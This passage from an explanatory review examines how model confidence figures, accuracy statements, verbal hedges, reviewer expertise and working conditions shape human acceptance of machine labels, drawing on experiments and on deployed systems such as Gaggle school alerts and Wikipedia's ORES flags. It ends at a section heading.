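A machine label can come with information about how much to trust it. A tag such as "toxic, 72%" gives the model's confidence in one label. A notice that the model "is right 87% of the time" gives its overall accuracy, which is the same for every text and so can't help a reviewer tell right labels from wrong ones. A language model's output can also include hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". Developers often hope this information will lead reviewers to accept the labels that are probably right and check the doubtful ones.

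### When a confidence figure should change the answer

Suppose two models each label 1,000 messages as "threat" or "not a threat". They state the same levels of confidence equally often, but one is well calibrated and the other is overconfident.

| Stated confidence | Number of labels | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 100 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 195 |
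| 95% | 500 | 475 | 400 |

A reviewer who judges 75% of messages correctly should compare that rate with the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. If the model is calibrated and her errors are independent of its errors, she is right two times out of three when she disagrees with a 60% label, so she should keep her answer. When she disagrees with a 95% label, she is right 14% of the time, so she should accept the label. If she relies on herself for the 60% labels and on the model for the rest, she gets 865 of 1,000 messages right, compared with 835 for the model alone and 750 for her alone.

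That gain disappears if the doubtful messages are hard for people too. If she judges only 55% of them correctly, the same strategy gives 825 right answers, fewer than the model gets alone. Good calibration isn't enough either, because a model could attach "83.5%" to all 1,000 labels and be perfectly calibrated without showing her which labels were more likely to be wrong. Confidence figures can direct reviewers to errors they can correct only if wrong labels are more common at low confidence and reviewers are more accurate than the model on those labels.

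With the overconfident model, she would defer to the labels with a stated confidence of 80%, which are right only 65% of the time, and would lose 30 correct answers as a result.

### Telling reviewers how accurate the model is

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked crowdworkers whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowdworkers had written the invented ones. A simple classifier based on word counts correctly labeled 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each group had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews.

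| Shown with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one invented | 69.7% |
| Label and shading on the most influential words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Explanations without a label helped only slightly. People working alone did no better than chance, while the model was right 87% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more often raised their score.

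People could become more accurate without becoming good at spotting errors. The group that saw shaded words agreed with 78.7% of labels. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it accepted about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. Shading randomly chosen words also increased agreement, to 73.4%. Lai and Tan compared acceptance of right and wrong labels in five groups. All five accepted right labels more often, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, including the group that saw the accuracy statement.

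Other groups were falsely told that the same model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Agreement fell only a little as the stated figure fell, and even the group that read "50%" followed the model more than the group that saw only the label. A label that is right half the time carries no information when there are two equally common categories, so rational updating predicts that the "50%" group would follow the model less. Adding that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered agreement by about 10%, to roughly the level of the label-only group, so some participants had probably not understood what 50% accuracy meant. Even those who read the clearer wording seem to have given the label some weight, perhaps because they doubted the statement or because the label acted as an anchor.

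Accurately telling people how often a good model is right does not guarantee that they will use it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but only 49.8% of their answers were right after they saw its answer, and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. People who were more confident in their first answer were less willing to change it. The odds of adopting a conflicting answer fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence. This reluctance makes sense only if people's confidence is a good guide to when they are right.

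### Confidence figures on individual labels

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, tested confidence figures with 30 people who had or were studying for a graduate degree. They read summaries of medical research papers and decided whether each paper belonged to the topic a classifier had assigned it, such as "mortality". Each person judged 12 papers with only the topic label and 12 with the label, a confidence figure and highlights on the sentences that had influenced the classifier. Half of the labels in each set were wrong.

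| Shown with the topic label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68.3% | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Confidence and highlights | 71.7% | 45.5% | 63.1% |

Calculated from the other published figures, people accepted 87 of 180 wrong labels in one condition and 82 in the other. None of the differences in performance was statistically significant. People nevertheless felt much surer of their decisions with the extra information, rating their confidence at 5.2 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.7. They also took 15 seconds longer per paper. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the confidence figure from that of the highlights, and it has no unassisted baseline because everyone saw the topic label.

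The classifier's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy on these papers. It assigned a topic only when its confidence was above 50%, and half of the labels were wrong, so its average confidence must have been higher than its accuracy. According to interviews, some people took a figure near 50% to mean "somewhat confident", although Qu and colleagues had explained that it meant "highly unsure". Two people rejected correct labels only because the confidence was close to 60%. Others accepted wrong labels when the confidence was high and the highlighted sentences contained words related to the topic.

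In an experiment from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers decided whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with labels from RoBERTa, a language model from the same generation as BERT. The researchers had corrected the model's poor calibration beforehand. It was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was highest and on 18 of the other 25, so seven of its eight errors had relatively low confidence.

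People working alone were 82% accurate and the model was 84% accurate, but people who saw its labels and confidence reached 89%. Right labels could contribute at most 84 points, so people must have rejected at least three in ten of the wrong labels. They must also have accepted at least 87% of the right ones. A person who accepted the 25 most confident labels and judged the other reviews with 82% accuracy would also have scored 89%. Some participants described a similar strategy: of the 90 who mentioned using the confidence figure, about a quarter said they trusted the model above a certain cut-off. For beer reviews the cut-off averaged 83%, which is about right because it is close to the accuracy of people working alone.

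Still, the experiment does not show that the confidence figures caused the improvement. The researchers wanted to know what explanations would add, so every group that saw labels also saw confidence figures. On beer reviews, explaining the label made people more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People also learned after each review whether they had been right, and moderators seldom get that feedback.

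In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared labels with and without confidence, which Bansal and colleagues did not do. They had 72 crowdworkers predict from census records, rather than text, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it would be right. The confidence figures were well calibrated, and the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from each confidence level.

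When the model's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the confidence score switched to the model's prediction more often than people who didn't. Below 80%, showing the score made little difference. The researchers do not report switches to right and wrong predictions separately, but most of the extra switches were probably to right ones, since the model was rarely wrong when its confidence was above 80%. Even so, final accuracy did not improve.

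Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing people with the model at each level of model confidence. When the model's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change. When its confidence was low, people were unsure too. Participants averaged 65% accuracy alone and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level, so at no level should people have preferred their own judgment. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, there were cases where people should have preferred their own judgment, because they could search the web.

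### Hedges in words

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested verbal hedges with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that half of these answers were wrong. One group saw the AI answers without hedges. Two others saw a hedge on half of the AI answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in an impersonal form ("It's unclear, but it seems"). A fourth group worked without AI. Everyone could search the internet.

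| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Because the questions were yes-or-no, everyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. First-person hedges therefore cut agreement with wrong AI answers from 67% to 52%, without reducing agreement with right ones. The 52% is still well above the 35% of people without AI who gave the same wrong answers. By the accuracy identity, an AI without hedges would have to be right about 75% of the time for people to answer more accurately with it than without AI, and an AI with first-person hedges would have to be right about 58% of the time.

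The hedges helped even though the researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge. A hedge therefore gave no information about whether an answer was right, but people seem to have taken it as a prompt to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. General caution was also bound to help, because the AI was right only half the time and people could do better by searching. With a more accurate AI, or a text that a reviewer cannot look up, random hedges would mostly waste time.

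The results give little sign that hedging some answers made people too trusting of the unhedged ones. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people were right 33% of the time in the impersonal group, 44% in the first-person group, and 33% in the group whose AI never hedged.

Wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. A table in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) shows that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". The task was a simulated trivia game without real model answers, so the figures show how people interpret the phrases, not whether the phrases help them.

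In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read explanations that GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave for their answers, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would rate the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, which participants never saw, would rank such a pair correctly 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out much of that information. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

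The researchers then had the models begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

However, people's own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those same questions. These figures imply that participants accepted about 86% of the model's right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. Accurate wording helped them tell which answers to doubt, but they usually could not correct them, because most did not know the subjects well, which included school and university physics.

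### When a confident label is wrong

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets some confident labels wrong, and a sensible reviewer will accept most of those wrong labels. In the invented example, the reviewer should defer to every 95% label she disagrees with, and she would then correct none of the calibrated model's 25 mistakes at that level.

High-confidence mistakes can also outnumber low-confidence ones. Suppose a calibrated model labels 9,000 messages with 95% confidence and 1,000 with 60%. It makes 450 mistakes in the first batch and 400 in the second. A team that reviewed only the second batch would miss more than half of the mistakes.

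Language models make this worse by overstating their confidence. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on about 65% of confidently worded answers. Multiplying such rates by how often models are confidently wrong gave a nearly 10% risk of people relying on a confident wrong answer, even with GPT-4o, the most accurate model tested. The calculation assumes that people accept confident answers equally often whether they are right or wrong.

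A certainty figure can raise people's confidence even when it has no connection with accuracy. In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues paired high and low certainty figures equally often with right and wrong verdicts. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that reports the same experiment, puts their confidence about 0.25 points higher when the model's certainty was high than when it was low, and only about 0.14 points higher when the verdict was right than when it was wrong.

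Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of miscalibrated confidence in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people which city a photograph showed, before and after showing them an AI's suggestion. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its suggestions raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when its average stated confidence matched its accuracy, 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. People followed more wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI and rejected more right ones from the underconfident AI. Only about a quarter of the people in either of these groups noticed that the stated confidence was off.

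In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and let them practise with feedback on every answer. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, and people followed fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions and rejected more correct ones, so their final accuracy was no better than without the warning.

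## Differences between reviewers: expertise, practice, attitude and working conditions

The same label, with the same confidence figure, can help one reviewer and mislead another. Researchers often attribute such differences to "expertise", but they can mean several things by it. A media lawyer has subject knowledge, though she may never have labelled a post. A crowdworker who has checked thousands of claims has practice at the task. Someone who uses chatbots every day is familiar with AI and may recognise its typical mistakes. Expertise can also mean skill relative to the model, so a reviewer who is more accurate than one model may be less accurate than its successor.

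Whether labels help can depend solely on how accurate a reviewer is without them. Suppose two reviewers see labels from a model that is 80% accurate, and each then judges 95% of the correctly labelled texts and 40% of the wrongly labelled ones correctly. Both are right 84% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40). If the first reviewer is right 70% of the time without labels and the second 90%, the labels raise the first reviewer's accuracy by 14 percentage points and lower the second's by six.

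### Practised and new annotators

Rosset, Grouin and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Named Entity Pre-Annotation for Out-of-Domain Human Annotation*, compared four "experts", meaning annotators who had done similar work in earlier years, with four annotators who were new to it and had just had some training. All eight marked names, organisations, amounts and similar items in French newspaper articles and debates of the European Parliament. The machine labels came from a program trained on broadcast news. About 79% of what it marked was right, but it found only 56% of what it should have marked.

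Each annotator worked on some passages without machine labels and on others with some or all of them. With all the labels, average F1 rose from 0.748 to 0.791 for the experts and from 0.682 to 0.742 for the novices. The time to annotate two passages fell from 109 minutes to 39 for the experts, but only from 152 to 104 for the novices. The experts gained a little less accuracy and saved much more time, perhaps because the novices still had to work out what each category meant.

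Averaging the published scores separately for each kind of text gives a more uneven picture.

| Annotators and text | F1 without machine labels | F1 with all machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, newspaper articles | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Novices, newspaper articles | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Experts, parliamentary debates | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Novices, parliamentary debates | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The program scored about 0.69 to 0.73 on the newspaper articles and 0.53 to 0.60 on the debates. The experts were furthest ahead of the program on the debates and gained nothing from its labels there, which fits the idea that relative skill matters. But each figure in the table averages only four annotations, and the experts' scores on individual debate passages ranged from 0.57 to 0.78 without machine labels. Eight people are too few to establish that experts and novices respond differently.

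Rosset and colleagues also looked for signs that the labels had misled annotators. Annotators who trusted the program too much would have overlooked more of the items it missed or kept more of its false ones. Instead, omissions fell from 18.9% to 16.5% and false additions from 8.9% to 7.1%. The researchers suggest that annotators could see they had to search for themselves because the program missed so much. However, the test was lenient because the gold standard was the majority vote of the same eight annotators, four of whom had seen any given machine label. If those four all approved a wrong label, it needed only one more vote to count as correct.

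### Journalists and lay readers

Journalists differ from crowdworkers in subject knowledge and practice. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers judge eight news items from fact-checking websites. Participants judged each item first on their own, then again after seeing a simulated AI's rating of its truthfulness. The AI was wrong about two of the eight items.

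The crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% after they saw the ratings. The journalists' accuracy did not change significantly (88% to 89%). The crowdworkers were about as accurate as the AI but made different mistakes, so they had much to gain from its ratings. The journalists were 13 points more accurate than the AI and made few mistakes that it could correct, so their lack of improvement needs no further explanation, such as a professional distrust of machines.

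The journalists followed the wrong ratings much less than the crowdworkers did. This may also be because their own judgments were more accurate, since someone who already knows that a story is false has little reason to accept a rating of "true". The researchers chose one clearly true and one clearly false story for the wrong ratings to make the errors easier to notice. Testing whether journalists are better at resisting bad advice would require comparing them with crowdworkers whose first answers to the same items were equally good. The study also had only two wrongly rated items, and a journalist may have already known one of the stories.

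Of the 27 journalists, eight saw only the rating, nine saw it with highlighted passages and a readability score, and ten saw it with a short written explanation. With the written explanations, the crowdworkers' accuracy did not differ significantly from the journalists', and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations can bring lay readers close to expert level. But a comparison with only ten journalists could easily miss a real difference. The explanations also came from people, not a model, so they may have been better than those a working system would provide.

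When working alone, crowdworkers who rated their own media literacy highly on a questionnaire were about as accurate as those who rated it low, and less accurate than journalists with similar ratings. The questionnaire therefore could not replace testing people on the task.

### Legal and policy experts

*Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023) asked 11 volunteers to decide from the captions of 200 Instagram posts whether the posts were sponsored. Four volunteers were legal experts on social media advertising, four had some experience annotating data, and three had none. Some of the volunteers saw a short note by GPT-3.5 under each caption. The note listed telling words, such as a brand name, and gave a reason why the post might or might not be sponsored. It did not state the model's label, but readers could usually infer it.

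| Annotators | Agreement with GPT-3.5, no notes | Agreement with GPT-3.5, notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Legal experts (two in each condition) | 77.5% | 92% |
| Others (five without notes, six with) | 81% | 88.5% |
| Four of the others, who worked both ways | 78.5% | 87% |

The legal experts show the largest difference, 14.5 points, but the two who worked without the notes were not the same people as the two who worked with them. Among annotators who saw no notes, some pairs agreed on only 66% of posts and others on 88.5%. The experts' difference could therefore come entirely from their own ideas of what counts as sponsored, and may not mean that knowledge of the law made them more open to the model's reasons. The four people who worked both ways offer a better comparison, although none of them was a legal expert and all of them saw the same posts twice.

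The study by Bertaglia and colleagues also can't show whether GPT-3.5's notes improved the labels, because there was no gold standard for the 200 posts. The researchers had instructed the model to choose "sponsored" when in doubt, to catch more hidden advertising. The two legal experts who saw its notes called 66.5% of posts sponsored, compared with 57.3% for the two who did not. The notes may have helped the first pair notice more hidden advertising, or biased them toward "sponsored".

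Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, studied four specialists in international policy, one of them an expert on India. The specialists labelled long interviews with people who influence India's policy on AI, choosing for each paragraph from 20 topics they had agreed on beforehand. Each specialist labelled one interview without help and another with GPT-4's choices already highlighted, so every interview was labelled once in each way.

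The experts' chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 averaged 0.44 when they didn't see its labels and 0.72 when they did. They also worked faster with the labels, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one expert because of interruptions. Agreement rose on all four interviews, by between 0.09 and 0.48. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but they calculated it as if the paragraphs were independent, even though the paragraphs came from only four people and four interviews. If the labels had no effect, agreement would still rise on all four interviews about one time in 16.

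The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that subject knowledge protects people from a label's influence, as does the finding that Berzak and colleagues' trained annotators left many of a parser's errors in place. The experiment can't show whether experts are more or less susceptible than novices, because it included no novices. It also can't separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of familiarity with AI, because all four experts had used language models before and said they liked having such help in their work.

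In an earlier stage, the experts drew up their own lists of topics, two of them with 22 suggestions from GPT-4. The assisted pair mostly merged or deleted suggestions and settled on 12 topics, while the other pair settled on 27. Five of the 20 topics in the group's final list matched none of GPT-4's suggestions. One of these was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on including although it took up little of the interviews. The comparison again involved only two people on each side, and the pairs read different interviews, which may explain some of the difference between them.

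### Fact-checkers who had practised

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues had much larger groups. Its third wave drew on the same pool of online workers as the first two, and by then many of them had practised on this task or on similar ones for other research teams. Working alone, they judged 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The model had low confidence on 280 sentences and was right on 60.5% of them. Unaided workers were right on 74.1% of those sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

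Quotations had helped people with these 280 sentences in the second wave, but now they made no significant difference. Showing quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence together significantly lowered accuracy, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Without the confidence figure, the drop was smaller and not significant.

The published figures for the second wave imply that people with the full display judged about 69% of these sentences correctly, almost the same as in the first wave. Unaided people's accuracy rose by seven points between the waves. Like the two invented reviewers at the start of this section, people who saw the display reached about the same accuracy whatever they could do alone, so only the more practised people were less accurate with the display than without it.

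A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, helps explain this pattern. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together often do worse than one of them alone. The combination is more likely to beat both when the person is more accurate than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task.

Over all 1,918 sentences, the model was more accurate (87.7%) than even the practised workers. Assistance raised these workers' accuracy on the full set, but not to the model's level. On the 280 doubtful sentences, people were more accurate than the model. The assistance that had worked in the second wave used the model to find quotations and left the verdict to people.

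Quotations stopped helping in the third wave, which the rule does not explain. People's lead over the model on the doubtful sentences had doubled since the second wave, from seven points to 14, so combining the two should have had a better chance of beating either alone. The quotations probably added little because practised workers had become good at finding the same evidence themselves.

Motivation may have a similar effect to practice. In the second wave, the gain from quotations was six points, but it was only 3.5 points, and not statistically significant, among people who could earn a bonus for accuracy. The experiment was too small to show that the two gains differed.

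The researchers did not assign anyone to practise, so less able workers may simply have dropped out between waves. Comparisons within the third wave are safer because its four experiments opened at the same time to the same pool of workers. However, some people took part in more than one of these experiments and could have carried habits from one display to another.

### Attitudes to AI and the effort of correcting it

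In Beck and colleagues' experiment with greenhouse-gas figures, 1,230 of the 2,784 reviewers answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task. The more sceptical of them accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more right ones, and were more accurate overall. Reviewers with more favourable views were still less accurate after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

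These reviewers may have done better for reasons other than their scepticism. The researchers measured attitudes but could not assign them, and sceptical people may also be more careful or know more about how AI fails. Urging reviewers to distrust the labels might not bring the same benefit, just as Li and colleagues' warning about an overconfident AI did not make people more accurate.

If attitudes matter, the choice of reviewers could bias an evaluation. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably have more favourable views of AI than most people, and so may miss more errors when they check a system's output. Attitudes can also change with use. Crowdworkers in the study by Schmitt and colleagues expected more of AI after using the version with written explanations, even though it had been wrong about a quarter of the items.

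An employer can more easily change how much effort a correction takes. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The others only had to click "incorrect". The group that had to type corrections rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' characteristics.

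The extra work therefore changed the kinds of errors people made more than the number. One table, for the company BlackBerry, may have contributed to this result. The AI's figure was right, but the rules on electricity emissions were so confusing that 79% of reviewers rejected it. Anything that discouraged rejections was bound to raise accuracy on that table.

For a team whose purpose is to find a model's mistakes, a drop in rejections is a problem even if overall accuracy holds up. Rejections could also drop if a moderator can approve a tag with one click but must write a justification to overrule it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each label is right and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a label takes no more work than accepting it.

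The researchers also made the first three figures all correct for half of the reviewers and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how reviewers judged the next seven. Perhaps they examined each figure afresh, or already had opinions about AI that were too firm for three examples to change. Early errors could also reduce trust only if reviewers noticed them. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of reviewers had no clear effect either, but it was small and few could expect to win it.

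These results come from tables of emissions, not from prose. Reviewers compared a number with a table on the same screen, and written rules determined which number was right. A moderator who doubts the tag "threat" has no such table, so she may be easier to sway than these reviewers, or the work of justifying a rejection may affect her more.

### Time pressure

Moderators often have only seconds to judge each post. Reading a label is faster than reading the text, so a tight time limit could make reviewers rely on the label more. None of the text experiments described so far compared tight and loose time limits.

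The nearest evidence comes from people judging images rather than text. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then estimated again at least two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimate. In each round, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

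The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. But in about 7% of cases, an expert whose own estimate had been right gave a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did make the experts' wrong estimates further from the truth.

Researchers who study advice on numerical estimates often measure its influence as follows:

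weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a moderator puts the chance that a post is toxic at 40%, sees a model's score of 60% and settles on 50%, she has given the score a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and 1 would mean she adopted it. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, although 0.5 would generally be reasonable for well-meant, independent advice. In a 2022 study of general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk, the average weight was 0.54.

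The researchers used a related statistical model for the pathologists, which estimates separate weights for the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The two weights were nearly equal, with the expert's slightly larger, and the AI's weight grew under time pressure. These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. An expert's second estimate would partly resemble the AI's even if she never saw it, because both follow the true percentage of tumour cells. Experts' estimates also vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the reversals might have happened without the AI. Measuring how many would have required a comparison group that made both estimates without seeing the AI's.

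More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues describe a similar finding from 2005 that less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a computer disagreed. Experienced doctors may also reject correct advice, so neither finding shows that experience makes people better at telling good advice from bad.

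Earlier studies of other kinds of automated aid found that people relied on the aid more under time pressure in some tasks and less in others, so the effect of time pressure on reviewers of text is hard to predict. A direct test would randomly assign moderators to short or long time limits, with and without labels, and count how often they accept correct labels and how often they accept incorrect ones.

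## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments. Organisations that use machine labels also keep records of their reviewers' decisions, often covering far more texts than an experiment could. Researchers can seldom tell from these records how far a label moved a judgment, because reviewers usually saw only the texts that the model had selected. Nobody judged those texts without the label or read the texts that the model had not selected.

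### Alerts about students' messages

Many American school districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of alerts from one such program, Gaggle, in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of these to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms set off by homework.

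The officials clearly did not accept every alert, but the share they dismissed depends on the software's accuracy as well as on their own:

share dismissed = p·u + (1 − p)·s

Here p is the share of alerts that are real concerns, u is the share of real concerns that staff dismiss, and s is the share of false alarms that they dismiss. Very different values can give the same result, as these invented cases show for 1,200 alerts.

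| Real concerns | Real concerns dismissed | False alarms upheld | Total dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 0 | 0 | 780 (65%) |
| 180 | 0 | 240 | 780 (65%) |
| 600 | 180 | 0 | 780 (65%) |

Staff make no mistakes in the top row. In the middle row they take 240 harmless messages seriously, perhaps because the alerts persuaded them. In the bottom row they dismiss 180 real concerns, perhaps because false alarms have made them sceptical. A second, independent reading of the messages could distinguish these cases, but it wouldn't measure the effect of the alert, because staff might have misjudged the same messages without one. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues had the same limitation, because every tweet carried a flag.

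A high dismissal share doesn't show that the model is bad either. In the base-rate example at the start, about 85% of flags were false alarms, although the model labelled roughly 95% of all messages correctly. Changing the software's settings can also change the share, even if reviewers judge messages the same way as before. After Gaggle wrongly detected nudity in a photography class's work, the district adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

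Working conditions probably affected the decisions too. The Lawrence Journal-World reported in December 2023 that the system had sent principals and administrators nearly 190 alerts in its first few weeks, many outside school hours. The superintendent said staff had not had enough training.

Records of what happened after an alert are also hard to interpret. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation. These figures show that alerts can have serious consequences, but not how many alerts were right. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged her offensive joke about killing Mexicans, made when friends teased her about her tan. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so officials may have passed the message on without believing it was a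 threat.

Even figures like these are rare. According to Lurye, companies closely guard their false-alert rates, and the Associated Press got the Lawrence data through a public records request. Student journalists had more trouble getting information about Gaggle and its replacement. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that in July 2026 a judge ordered the district to pay their side's legal costs because the district had violated the state's open-records law when they asked for it.

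### Wikipedia edits on either side of a threshold

Wikipedia's records are more useful, because unflagged edits appear in the same public list as flagged ones and volunteers can undo either. A model called ORES scores each edit on the probability that it is damaging. A tool called RCFilters then marks edits that score above certain thresholds, using yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging".

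Volunteers undo flagged edits more often than unflagged ones, but they would do so even without the flags because flagged edits are worse on average. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, therefore used a method economists call regression discontinuity, comparing only edits that scored just above or just below the flagging threshold. These edits are almost equally likely to be damaging, so a sudden jump in reversals at the threshold measures the effect of the flag.

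Suppose a platform flags every message with a threat score above 0.50. Moderators remove 8% of messages that score 0.48 and 9% of those that score 0.49, but 20% of those that score 0.51 and 21% of those that score 0.52. The removal rate rises 11 points between 0.49 and 0.51, partly because higher-scoring messages are slightly worse. To remove that part, a researcher extends each trend to the threshold. At 0.50, the lower trend reaches 10% and the upper one starts from 19%, so the flag raises the removal rate by nine points.

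TeBlunthuis and colleagues did this with edits to 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. They left out edits made by bots and kept only those that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. An edit counted as reversed if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. For each threshold they fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of reversal = c + αd + τF + βdF

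Here d is the edit's score minus the threshold, and F is 1 if the edit has a flag and 0 if it doesn't. The constant c is set separately for each language edition, so their rates of reversal can differ. α is the slope below the threshold, and β is the change in slope above it. At the threshold d is zero, so the only difference between flagged and unflagged edits is τ, and the flag multiplies the odds of reversal by e^τ.

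The method assumes that editors cannot fine-tune their scores to stay just below a threshold, and that only the flag changes at the threshold. The researchers think the first assumption is safe, because few vandals would go to that trouble. The second is doubtful at the red threshold, because some language editions had bots that automatically undid edits above it. These bots may have caused part of the jump there.

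### Registered and unregistered editors

When people edit Wikipedia without an account, the list shows their internet address instead of a username. Moderators tend to watch these unregistered editors closely. The table gives the estimated chance of reversal at the two lower thresholds, using English Wikipedia as the example.

| Flag and type of editor | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
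|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging", unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging", registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging", unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging", registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

The flags affected registered editors more than unregistered editors, which narrowed the gap between the groups. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap fell from 18 points to about six. But at the "very likely damaging" threshold, where the bots were active, the flag had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors.

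The researchers count the narrower gap as an improvement in fairness. Hill explains on his blog, copyrighteous (2026), that the gap narrowed even though ORES itself was biased against unregistered editors. Because the model overestimated how often their edits were damaging, an unregistered editor's edit was less likely to be damaging than a registered editor's edit with the same score. Reverting both groups' edits at the same rate for a given score would therefore still be too harsh on unregistered editors.

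In another comparison, the "maybe damaging" flag had the opposite effect and widened the gap between newer and more established editors. Registered editors without a profile page are usually newer to Wikipedia. The flag raised their chance of reversal from 5.6% to 18.1%, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for registered editors with a profile page.

### Whether the extra reversals were right

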